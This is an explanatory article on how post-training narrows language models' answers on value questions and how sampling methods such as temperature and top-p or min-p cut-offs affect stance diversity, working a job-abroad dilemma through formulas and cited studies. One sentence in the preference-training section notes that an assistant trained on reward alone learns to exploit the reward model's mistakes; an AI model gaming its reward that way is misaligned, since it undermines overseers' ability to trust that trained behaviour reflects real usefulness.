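# Sampling methods for diversifying language model outputs, and how far they can represent the diversity of human values

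## Diversity of wording, of content and of values

Sampling methods are ways of choosing which text a language model writes. Someone who wants more varied answers from a chatbot can, without retraining any model, change how the program draws each word, ask for several answers at once, vary the prompt or combine several models. How useful the extra variety is depends on what varies, since ten answers to a moral question can differ in every sentence and still recommend the same thing. If the aim is to reflect a population's values, somebody has to check which positions the answers take and how often.

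### How a model writes

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then computes a new distribution, given everything so far including the token just drawn, and the process repeats until the draw produces a marker that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the steps:

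$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose a language model is asked whether a woman should take a good job abroad when her ageing father needs care. A stance is the position on a value question that an answer expresses, whatever its wording. Here, stance A is that she should go and stance B is that she should stay. The model begins its answer with "Go" with probability 0.45, "Stay" with probability 0.25 and "She" with probability 0.30. Either of the first two words determines the stance. After "She", the model continues with "should" and is then equally likely to say "go" or "stay". Stance A therefore has probability 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60, and stance B has probability 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.40.

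That 60% is the total probability of all the texts that express A, not the probability of any single token. A real model can produce far too many such texts to list, so researchers usually draw many answers and count how many express A. Temperature is a number that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities before each token is drawn, so it affects the stance only through the choice of individual tokens.

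### Base models and post-training

The running example needs a population as well. Suppose that in a survey 60% of people say the woman should go and 40% say she should stay, the same split as in the model's answers. There is a reason to expect something like this from a base model, meaning a model that has learned only to predict text and has had no training as an assistant. Its training penalises it by $-\log q$ whenever it gave probability $q$ to the token that actually came next. If 60% of the relevant texts take stance A and the model gives A probability $q$, the average penalty is

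$$-0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln (1-q)$$

which is smallest at exactly $q = 0.6$. There it comes to 0.673. At $q = 0.9$ it is 0.984, so a model that exaggerates the majority loses more on the minority's texts than it gains on the others.

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) rest their case for base models on this property, though they caution that overfitting, or hints in the text about which answer is coming, may complicate it. A larger gap in the argument is that the people who wrote the training text are not a representative sample of any country. When Sorensen and colleagues compared five base models' answers to multiple-choice opinion questions with Americans' answers, the Jensen–Shannon distance (0 for identical distributions, larger for less similar ones) was between 0.36 and 0.43. They put the distance between Japan and the United States at 0.26, so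 these base models were further from American opinion than Japanese opinion is. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe base models as only "somewhat" aligned with the opinions in their training data. A base model that reproduces a 60/40 split exactly is an idealisation, but it is useful because any later change in the split then has an identifiable cause.

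Post-training, the later stage of training, turns a base model into an assistant. The model learns from demonstrations of good answers, from people's preferences between answers, or from rewards. Commonly, people rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the assistant towards answers with high predicted ratings. Sorensen and colleagues object that this method fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement between people as noise. Post-training often leads to mode collapse, in which a model's answers concentrate on a few typical ones although many others are acceptable.

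### Three things that can vary

Diversity is a property of a set. A single answer cannot be diverse, as *Mind the Gap* (2025), a paper on more varied decoding, points out. Within a set, *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) separates diversity of form, meaning sentence patterns and vocabulary, from diversity of content, meaning what the sentences convey. Values call for a further distinction, because answers with different content may still share a stance. Here are two sets of four answers to the question about the job:

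| First set | Second set |
|---|---|
| She should take the job. | She should take the job. |
| Accept the offer and go. | She should not take the job. |
| Go, because such an offer may never come again. | She should take the job abroad. |
| Go, and spend part of the salary on a carer. | She should not take the job abroad. |

In the first set, the top two answers differ only in wording. The other two add content, one a reason and the other a plan. All four express stance A. The second set contains both stances, although its vocabulary barely varies.

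Automatic measures can easily rank these sets in the wrong order. A common one turns each answer into a list of word counts and computes the cosine similarity of the lists, which is 1 when two answers use the same words equally often and 0 when they share none. The top two answers of the first set have only "the" in common, and their similarity is 0.2. The top two of the second set contradict each other, but their similarity is 0.91. *Multi-Novelty* (2025), which proposes a brainstorming method for more varied text, uses a version that gives rare words more weight and calls the resulting score "semantic diversity". Even with this weighting, the score still depends on which words occur.

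Measures of meaning do somewhat better, but their results depend on which answers count as having the same meaning. Semantic entropy sorts answers into groups with the same meaning and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. If a new reason counts as a new meaning, the first set falls into groups of two, one and one, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. The second set falls into two groups of two, with an entropy of 1 bit, so the set with only one stance again looks more diverse. If the groups depend on the recommendation alone, the entropy is 0 bits for the first set and 1 bit for the second. *More Is Not More* (2026), a study of opinion diversity in simulations with language models, treats semantic entropy as a useful complement for open-ended questions, where a wide spread can reflect several reasonable viewpoints, but not as a substitute for human judgment. Human judgment is also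 an imperfect standard, since the study's annotators agreed with one another only modestly.

A reply can also take a stance without recommending anything. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One reply wishes the user strength from their faith, and another remarks that healing takes time. Both console the user without arguing for anything, so a count of explicit opinions would miss that the first affirms a religious outlook and the second is secular.

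### Coverage and proportion

Once the stances are identified, coverage and proportion can be measured separately. Coverage is whether a set of answers expresses a given stance at least once. Proportion is how often each stance appears over many answers. The second set in the table covers both A and B but splits them 50/50. No set of four answers could split them 60/40, since the nearest possible splits are 50/50 and 75/25.

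Coverage takes fairly few draws for the base model in the example. Four independent draws all express A with probability 0.6⁴, about 0.13, and all express B with probability 0.4⁴, about 0.03, so about 84% of such sets contain both stances. Establishing the proportion takes more draws. With a hundred answers, the standard error is still about five percentage points, so 52 answers for A would not be strong evidence against a true 60%.

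A model can also fail on coverage when its proportions are nearly correct. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give the example of a group whose members choose three answers in shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, while a model produces them at 70%, 30% and 0%. Only 10% of the probability is misplaced, but the model never produces the answer chosen by one person in ten.

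Coverage has a loophole of its own, because a model can raise it by generating more and more views, including views that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair it with validity. If $H$ is the set of views that people support and $M$ the set that the model produces, with paraphrases counted once, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|}$$

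Here coverage is the share of all supported stances that appear in the set. The first set in the table has coverage 1/2 and validity 1. If the second set gained a fifth answer that nobody in the population supports, such as that the woman should toss a coin, its coverage would stay at 1 and its validity would fall to 2/3.

### Three aims

The model's purpose determines which of the two quantities matters. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three aims, and later work has largely kept their names for these aims.

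**Overton pluralism** asks a model to present all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. A developer may add limits such as safety rules. This aim requires coverage, so a single reply that sets out the case for going and the case for staying would meet it, whatever the survey found. But someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and deciding badly produces false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the reply could also state how much support each view has, which they found current models struggled to do.

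**Steerable pluralism** requires a model to answer faithfully from a given perspective, such as a value, a culture or a school of thought, when told to. This requires coverage only on request. The model must be able to make the case for staying when a user asks for it, but how often it does so unasked is irrelevant. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a change in the answer isn't necessarily a success, since naming a group in a prompt may call up a stereotype of its members rather than their views.

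Under **distributional pluralism**, a model gives each answer with the same probability as a chosen population. This requires proportion, and exact proportion also provides coverage, because enough draws will include every stance that somebody holds. In the example, the model would say "go" in 60% of its answers and "stay" in 40%. Developers must first decide whose opinions to match, and for many open-ended questions nobody has collected the frequencies. A harmful opinion that is common in the population would also be common in the output.

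These aims can conflict, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. An Overton answer names both options every time, while a distributional model usually names one. If women who really had such an offer each asked a distributional model once, four in ten would read that they should stay. Answering this way is hard to defend as advice, but it makes much more sense for the uses they list for the distributional aim, such as simulating a population or testing a survey before giving it to real respondents.

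### Measuring values on two scales

Real populations do not divide neatly into A and B, so researchers borrow scales from survey research. Much of the work on language models uses two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, which has covered people's beliefs in many countries since the early 1980s. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the first scale, traditional versus secular-rational values, measures how important religious doctrine is in a society. The second, survival versus self-expression values, measures how free people are from obligations to their kin when they plan their lives. Zhang and colleagues describe the second scale a little differently, as running from economic and physical security to individual autonomy. The two replies about loss differ on the first scale, while the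 question about the job abroad falls mainly on the second.

The same announcement's claim that human belief systems "boil down to" these two dimensions is too strong for judging a chatbot's answers. According to Inglehart and Welzel, the dimensions account for more than 70% of the variation between countries on ten indicators, but that figure does not measure disagreement among people within a country. Other instruments make finer distinctions. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested a questionnaire for 19 values on 53,472 people, and it measured 15 of the values reliably in the vast majority of groups.

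A position on a scale also leaves out how strongly someone holds a view. Two people may both think the woman should stay, one as a mild preference and the other as a duty that no salary could outweigh. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) try to measure this strength, drawing on theories of moral foundations, duties and rights as well as Schwartz's values. When several language models rated how strongly a text supports or opposes a value, they often disagreed about whether the text was for or against it, with a sign-flip rate of 48%. Ranking texts against one another reduced the rate to 29%.

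Zhang and colleagues accept that the two dimensions do not cover all values, and use them as a minimum requirement. If a method cannot produce variety along dimensions this broad, there is little reason to expect it to do so along finer ones. However, a method that meets the requirement may still miss most of what Schwartz and Cieciuch measure.

### Where to intervene

A developer who wants stance B to appear can act at three points. The first is generation, where the developer leaves the model's parameters fixed and changes only the sampling, the prompt or the way answers are combined. Such methods take little compute and are reversible, but they can only work with what the model produces. Wu and Bodhwani note that reweighting can shift probability among the answers present but cannot add a missing one.

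Training changes the model's parameters. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, trains one small model to present several perspectives, whereas earlier systems coordinated several models. Training, too, can miss views, because people who choose between candidate answers can't pick a view that none of the answers expresses.

Evaluation affects outputs indirectly, by determining which model or setting a developer keeps. A developer who measures diversity by vocabulary would choose the model or setting that produced the first set in the table over the one that produced the second. The product would then omit the case for staying, even though nobody had decided to exclude it.

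## How post-training narrows a model's answers

When a base model splits 60/40 on the question of the job abroad, post-training can remove most of the minority stance, even if no rater objects to it. The standard formula for preference training shows how this could happen, but experiments on real models show that it explains only part of this loss and that some of the lost variation was not worth keeping.

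### What preference training maximises

In preference training, the model that predicts people's ratings, or reward model, gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$. Developers then train the assistant $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from which this stage starts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers sampled from the assistant $\pi$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows as the assistant's probabilities move away from the reference model's. A larger KL penalty weight β keeps the assistant closer to the reference model. Developers include the penalty because an assistant trained on reward alone learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

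The best possible assistant under this objective has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reason is that the objective can be rewritten as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Its first term does not depend on the assistant, and its second is never positive and reaches zero only at $\pi = \pi^*$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that this kind of training amounts to matching a target distribution. If the target is narrow, a better training algorithm only reaches the narrow result more reliably.

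Suppose for now that each stance has a single text. In the ratio of the two probabilities $Z$ cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}\right)$$

If both answers earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and the 60/40 split does not change. GX-Chen and colleagues consider this a defect because it keeps rare but correct solutions rare. It would be an advantage for distributional pluralism, provided the reference model already matched the population's proportions.

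### From a slight majority to near-unanimity

Rewards for the two stances are unlikely to be equal. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of raters who prefer A to B depends only on the difference in reward:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If 60% of raters prefer the advice to go, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If 51% prefer it, the gap is 0.04. The gap is divided by β before taking the exponential, so a small β can make even a gap of 0.04 decisive. The table shows the share of the optimal model's answers that recommend going when the reference model has a 60/40 split.

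| KL penalty weight β | 51% of raters prefer A | 60% of raters prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 98.9% |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | over 99.99% |

The effect is large because always giving the majority answer raises expected reward by more than it raises the KL penalty. With a 60% majority and β = 0.1, an assistant that always says "go" gains 0.4 × 0.41, or about 0.16, in expected reward over one that keeps the 60/40 split. Its KL divergence from that split is ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51, so the penalty is only about 0.05. The optimum is slightly below 100% because keeping a few of the minority answers reduces the penalty by more than it reduces expected reward.

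Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. They point out that without a KL penalty, the optimal model gives the majority's answer every time, even if the majority is only 51% of raters. Close divisions are common. They cite two projects in which trained raters disagreed with one another or with the researchers in 23% to 37% of cases. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that where subpopulations disagree, standard preference training amplifies the majority's preference by several orders of magnitude, and proposes a modified objective, Soft Preference Learning, as a remedy.

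Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes the narrowing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty counteracts. Xiao and colleagues blame the penalty itself, because it carries the reference model's biases into the result. This happens even in the mild case in the table's first row, where raters divide 60/40 but the optimum is 69/31, because the formula multiplies the raters' odds by the reference model's odds. With β = 1 and an evenly split reference model, the result would be exactly 60/40. Stopping training early reduces the distortion but doesn't correct the target. The disagreement is more about what the target should be than about the mathematics. Xiao and colleagues want the model to reproduce the division among raters, which is a sensible aim only if the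 raters resemble the population.

Xiao and colleagues also looked for preference collapse in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they drew two answers and compared their probabilities. The reference model very often favoured one answer almost completely, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. This is evidence about pairs of texts, not about stances. Two texts of different lengths can have enormously different probabilities because each additional token multiplies the probability by another number below 1, and Xiao and colleagues consider this a likely explanation. They also cite an earlier result that is more closely related to values, in which Shibani Santurkar and others found that language models often gave more than 99% probability to the dominant opinion.

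### The pull of typical text

The reward gap in these examples came from a real difference of opinion among raters. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, describe a route to the same result in which the raters have no preference between the stances at all. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may reward typical wording whatever it recommends. The paper calls this typicality bias and measures typicality by the base model's own probability for a text. The reward then has three parts:

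$$r = u + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the answer's real usefulness, α is the weight that raters give to typicality, and $\epsilon$ is noise that is the same for every answer to the prompt. When this reward goes into the formula for the optimum, the noise cancels, and $\exp(\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}} / \beta)$ is just $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ raised to the power α/β. Together with the factor of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ already there, this gives

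$$\pi^* \propto e^{u/\beta} \times \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\gamma} \quad \text{with} \quad \gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$$

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, and a power greater than 1 favours answers that were already more probable. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, γ is 6. The 60/40 split between two equally useful answers has odds of 1.5, which become 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, giving a split of about 92/8. Lowering the temperature to 1/6 would do the same if temperature acted on whole answers instead of single tokens.

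However, the power γ applies to the probability of each text, not to the total probability of each stance. Suppose the base model recommends going in three different texts, each with probability 0.20, and recommends staying in one text with probability 0.40. With γ = 6, the text for staying gets about 96% of the probability, even though the base model recommended going 60% of the time. Typicality bias therefore favours the most standard text, which need not express the majority's view.

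To test for the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of the higher helpfulness rating. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted statistically for correctness, α was lower, at 0.46 to 0.49.

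Four other preference datasets showed the same pattern. Across five base models, the preferred answer was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. These comparisons did not control for correctness, and in one dataset the judgments came from GPT-4 instead of people. Model raters may well share the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a paper on language models as judges, cites evidence that they prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself found that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable text when it acts as a judge.

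The HelpSteer estimates warrant caution for two reasons. First, equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and if clear prose is both more predictable and more helpful, part of α is a reward for good writing. Second, Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the α in the formula multiplies the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, 0.57 per unit of the average corresponds to 0.0057 per unit of the total. With β = 0.1, γ would then be about 1.06, and the 60/40 split would become 61/39. A γ of 6 illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate for any real chatbot.

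The measured bias could still change the balance of stances if texts expressing one stance were consistently more typical than the others. An advantage of one standard deviation in typicality corresponds to a reward gap of at least ln 1.42, or about 0.35, and a gap of that size multiplies the odds by about 33 at β = 0.1. But nobody labelled the HelpSteer answers by stance, so the test can't show whether conventionally worded answers also tend to express majority opinions. The test provides evidence of a bias in style and perhaps content, but an effect on values is so far only inferred.

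### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Formulas for an optimum leave open what happens in an actual training run, which has several stages and usually stops before any optimum. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the loss through Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers released a copy after every stage. All thirteen models in the study have about seven billion parameters. Three routes lead from the same base model:

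- Olmo 3 Think first imitates about 2.3 million worked examples of reasoning, all written by two other models (supervised fine-tuning). It then learns from pairs of better and worse answers by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which pursues the KL-regularised objective without a separate reward model. Finally it goes through reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check.
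- Olmo 3 Instruct goes through the same three stages with different data. Its fine-tuning starts from the fine-tuned Think model and uses about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without the reasoning.
- The RL-Zero models skip the first two stages and apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, from summaries and programming to stories and contested topics. They measured diversity mainly by turning each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averaging the distances between the lists. The table gives the change at each stage in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

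| Route | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The answers became less varied in meaning, though not in wording. In story writing, Think's vocabulary diversity score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Averaged over tasks, 16 answers from the base model contained the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct answers, compared with about 1.8 for the finished models.

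Think's diversity fell most steeply during fine-tuning on demonstrations, which involves no reward and no β, so neither typicality bias among raters nor a reward gap in the training objective can directly explain the drop. Fine-tuning uses the same logarithmic penalty as base-model training, so the model moves towards the proportions of answers in its demonstrations. If both teacher models always advised the woman to go, a well-trained student model would too. Instruct's fine-tuning data came from more sources, and Instruct recovered a median of 40% of the diversity that Think had lost at that stage. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data determines when and how sharply diversity falls, though not the low level at which both routes end. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct's fine-tuning began from a model that had already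 lost much of its diversity, and some of the recovery may come from retraining such a model.

The formula fits the last stage, reinforcement learning, badly. Olmo 3 uses no KL penalty there, so the theory predicts that the model will concentrate entirely on the answers with the highest reward. Yet Think's diversity rose slightly, and the RL-Zero models kept nearly all of theirs. Many different texts can earn the same reward if a program checks only the result, and training may end long before the optimum. RL-Zero's variety came with lower accuracy, as its variants answered 50% to 61% of school-level maths problems correctly at the first attempt, against 93% for Think. The formula is a better guide to the DPO stage, where Instruct's diversity fell by 23 points. Think's fell little at that stage, probably because it had little diversity left.

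The most relevant task for value questions is PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, on which Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity. The paper also counts TruthfulQA as a value task, with a loss of 79%, but that test is about popular misconceptions, so less varied answers may be an improvement. The study also measured how much the answers to one prompt contradicted each other. On PRISM, Think's answers still contradicted one another more than they agreed, while Instruct's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues interpret the Instruct result as a narrowing of stance as well as form, but they could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected different stances or incoherence. They acknowledge that their measures can detect a narrower distribution but can't identify which perspectives are missing. The study establishes that content was lost, but because no one classified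 the answers by position, a loss of values is only plausible.

The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could itself have made their answers more alike. To test this, the researchers made the three models skip the reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. Diversity barely changed, apart from small gains in story writing and instruction-following. The narrowing is therefore in the models' weights rather than the format of their replies. Without the reasoning, accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on the six tasks with checkable answers.

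Karouzos and colleagues go further and conclude that changes at generation time cannot solve the problem alone, but their experiment does not support so general a claim. They removed the model's reasoning at one temperature and did not ask for several answers at once. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that verbalized sampling, which does ask for several answers, restores much of the base model's variety in creative writing. A model can have a narrow distribution of answers to one prompt even if it has learned a good deal about the alternatives.

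### Quality control and longer answers

Less variety can be an improvement when the lost answers were wrong. A base model that gives five different wrong answers to a sum is more diverse than an assistant that gives the right one. To separate the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among correct ones, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers and compared the fall in diversity among all answers with the fall among correct ones. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the narrowing remained in instruction following, 57% to 64% in mathematics, and less than 10% in one of two programming tests. The question about the ageing father has no answer key, so this calculation can't be done for it.

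Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that quality control and the merging of answers explain most of the apparent loss. They compared the seven-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2 on 434 short controversial questions and 50 open-ended questions from a dataset of forum posts and researchers' prompts. As others had found, the chat model repeated itself more. On the controversial questions, the vocabulary overlap between two of its answers was 0.36, against 0.17 for the base model (1 means identical sets of words), but the chat model's answers were also eleven times as long.

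Lake and colleagues tested whether post-training had removed anything useful. They drew five base-model answers to each open-ended question and had GPT-4 rate how helpful each one was and how much of it the chat model's answer already contained. Base-model answers with new material tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly repeated the chat model's answer. One long chat-model answer often covered the content of several short base-model answers.

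To examine stances directly, Lake and colleagues then had GPT-4 sort five answers to each controversial question into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers were a plain yes or no, while the chat model gave "both" much more often and its answers were more consistent. They describe this as a move from distributional to Overton pluralism. In the running example, every reply would then cover both stances, but the replies would no longer show that 60% of people favour one side.

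This result is compatible with the amplification of reward gaps, which can produce it when there is a third possible answer. Suppose that 5% of the base model's answers are balanced replies that discuss both options, and the rest are split 60/40 between going and staying. If 60% of raters prefer the balanced reply to either one-sided reply, and raters have no preference between those two, the balanced reply rises to 75% of answers at β = 0.1. Amplification can therefore nearly eliminate a minority stance or promote an answer that includes it, depending on which answers the raters compare and which they prefer.

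Of the experiments described here, the sorting of yes and no answers comes closest to measuring values, but many of its questions are disputes about facts, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. Lake and colleagues did not study subjective questions tied to people's identity. They found no sign that training had systematically suppressed particular viewpoints, but warned against assuming the same for other, higher-stakes settings. Their models are small and date from 2023. A reply can also be labeled "both" even if it mentions the father's needs in half a sentence and then recommends the job at length. They did not test steerability, so we don't know whether the chat model could still argue only for staying if a user asked.

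The last experiment in the same paper tested whether the base model could imitate the chat model. Given examples of the chat model's replies and a summary of the target reply, the base model produced answers that resembled the chat model's almost as closely as those resembled each other. On the open-ended questions, the closest of five attempts had a similarity of 0.33, compared with 0.34 between two replies from the chat model. Lake and colleagues infer that post-training selects from what the base model could already write and adds little to it. A sampling method that uses only the chat model depends on prompts being able to recover answers the model has stopped giving, which this experiment does not show.

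## Temperature and cut-offs on the next token

The easiest way to look for answers that a chat model has almost stopped giving is to change how the program samples each token. This can recover a rare stance, but it gives a developer little control over how often each stance appears, and the text usually becomes incoherent at temperatures far below those needed to reverse a severe loss of diversity.

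### Four ways to reshape a distribution

Temperature $T$ raises every token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At temperature T = 1, the model's token probabilities are unchanged. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and the model gives the same answer every time. As T grows, all tokens in the vocabulary approach equal probability, including those that make no sense at that point in the sentence.

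Cut-offs remove the least probable tokens and rescale the rest. Three are common:

- Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.
- Min-p keeps every token with $p_i \ge p_{\text{base}} \times p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most probable token and $p_{\text{base}}$ is a setting. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, introduced it and recommend a setting between 0.05 and 0.1.

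Suppose the first token of a chat model's answer about the job abroad is "Go" with probability 0.64, "She" with 0.16, "Stay" with 0.09 and "Perhaps" with 0.04. Another 28 tokens, none of which fits as a first word, share the remaining 0.07 equally. The table gives the percentages after the program raises the temperature to 2 and then applies a cut-off.

| Token | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 2, top-k with k = 3 | T = 2, top-p with p = 0.9 | T = 2, min-p at 0.1 |
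|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 64.0 | 25.8 | 53.3 | 28.6 | 47.1 |
| She | 16.0 | 12.9 | 26.7 | 14.3 | 23.5 |
| Stay | 9.0 | 9.7 | 20.0 | 10.7 | 17.6 |
| Perhaps | 4.0 | 6.5 | 0 | 7.1 | 11.8 |
| 28 unsuitable tokens | 7.0 | 45.2 | 0 | 39.3 | 0 |

Doubling the temperature takes a lot of probability away from "Go", but "Stay" gains less than one percentage point. Nearly all of it goes to the unsuitable tokens, because there are so many of them. Top-p includes 22 of these 28 tokens before it reaches 90% of the probability. Top-k removes them all, but it also removes "Perhaps". The same k would also exclude many suitable words where hundreds fit, and include unsuitable ones where only one fits. Min-p removes only the unsuitable tokens here, because each is only a sixteenth as probable as "Go".

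Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about rainbows that breaks off after "dispersion of". The model gave "light" a 98.3% probability of being the next token at temperature 1, but only 34.4% at temperature 3. At the higher temperature, top-p raised this to 38.2%, while min-p raised it to 80.9% and left "sunlight" as the only alternative, at 19.1%.

### Flattening a 92/8 split

Suppose each stance is one complete answer and temperature acts on whole answers. If the model's odds of giving A against B are $o$, temperature changes them to $o^{1/T}$. In the running example, the typicality exponent γ = 6 turned a 60/40 split into 92/8, or odds of about 11.4. At T = 2 the odds fall to 3.4, a split of about 77/23. At T = 6 they fall to 1.5, which restores the original 60/40 split.

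The recovery is exact only if typicality caused all of the distortion. If a reward gap had also multiplied A's odds by 10, to 114, T = 6 would give about 69/31. A temperature of 11.7 would restore the population's split in this case too, but a developer can find that number only by dividing the logarithm of the model's odds by the logarithm of the population's odds. The result differs from question to question, so no single temperature suits a whole survey.

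If the population instead favours B, no temperature can reproduce that preference. Raising probabilities to the same positive power preserves their order, so A stays more likely than B at every temperature, and the split only approaches 50/50 as the temperature rises. Cut-offs also preserve the order of the tokens they keep.

Cut-offs can also remove the minority stance altogether. Suppose stance A has a probability of 92% and stance B has 8%. Top-p at 0.9 keeps only A, since A alone exceeds 90%. Min-p at 0.1 also drops B, because its threshold is 0.092. If the program applies T = 2 first, both stances survive either cut-off. If it applies the cut-off first, B is removed and no temperature can restore it. A user who sets both numbers often doesn't see which order the program applies them in.

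Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, object that the best setting for each of these cut-offs changes with the task and the temperature. Their alternative, which has no setting, keeps a token only if its probability is at least $\sum_j p_j^2$, the chance that two independent draws would give the same token. They report good results in mathematics, reasoning and story writing at high temperatures. But when two options share all the probability unevenly, the rule always removes the less likely one. For a 60/40 split, the threshold is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, which only the 60% option reaches. A model that had to choose between "go" and "stay" would therefore always recommend the likelier one.

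A moderately higher temperature looks much more useful for coverage. Raising B's probability from 8% to 23% increases the chance that ten independent answers include it at least once from about 57% to about 92%.

### Answers made of many tokens

One reason real answers behave less neatly is that people can express a stance in many ways. Suppose A still has 92% and a single text, while B's 8% consists of eight texts with 1% each. Temperature on whole texts then gives a split of about 55/45 at T = 2 and 36/64 at T = 3. At T = 3, B is therefore the more common stance, even though A's text is still the most probable single text. At very high temperatures, a stance's share depends only on how many texts express it. That number depends on the language and how the program divides it into tokens, not on how many people hold the view.

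Applying temperature token by token also gives different results from applying it to whole texts. In the earlier example, three texts favoured going and a single, more probable text favoured staying, and a γ of 6 raised the probability of staying to 96%. A temperature of 6 on whole texts would exactly restore the original split of 60% for going and 40% for staying. But if the first token decides between "Go" and "Stay", token-level temperature reduces the odds of staying at that token from 21 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. This gives about 37% for going and 63% for staying, so even a developer who knew the exponent precisely could not reverse the collapse this way.

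A single temperature also applies to every token, whether or not the stance depends on it. Only a few tokens determine whether the answer favours going or staying, and most of the others have one sensible continuation, as in the sentence about rainbows. If each draw has a 1% chance of producing an unsuitable token, only about 37% of 100-token answers contain none. Nguyen and colleagues tested a small model, Mistral 7B, on school-level maths problems without any cut-off. Its accuracy was 29.6% at T = 0.7, 17.5% at T = 1 and zero at T = 1.5. A temperature of 6, though it follows from the algebra, would therefore be unusable in practice.

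### The dispute over min-p

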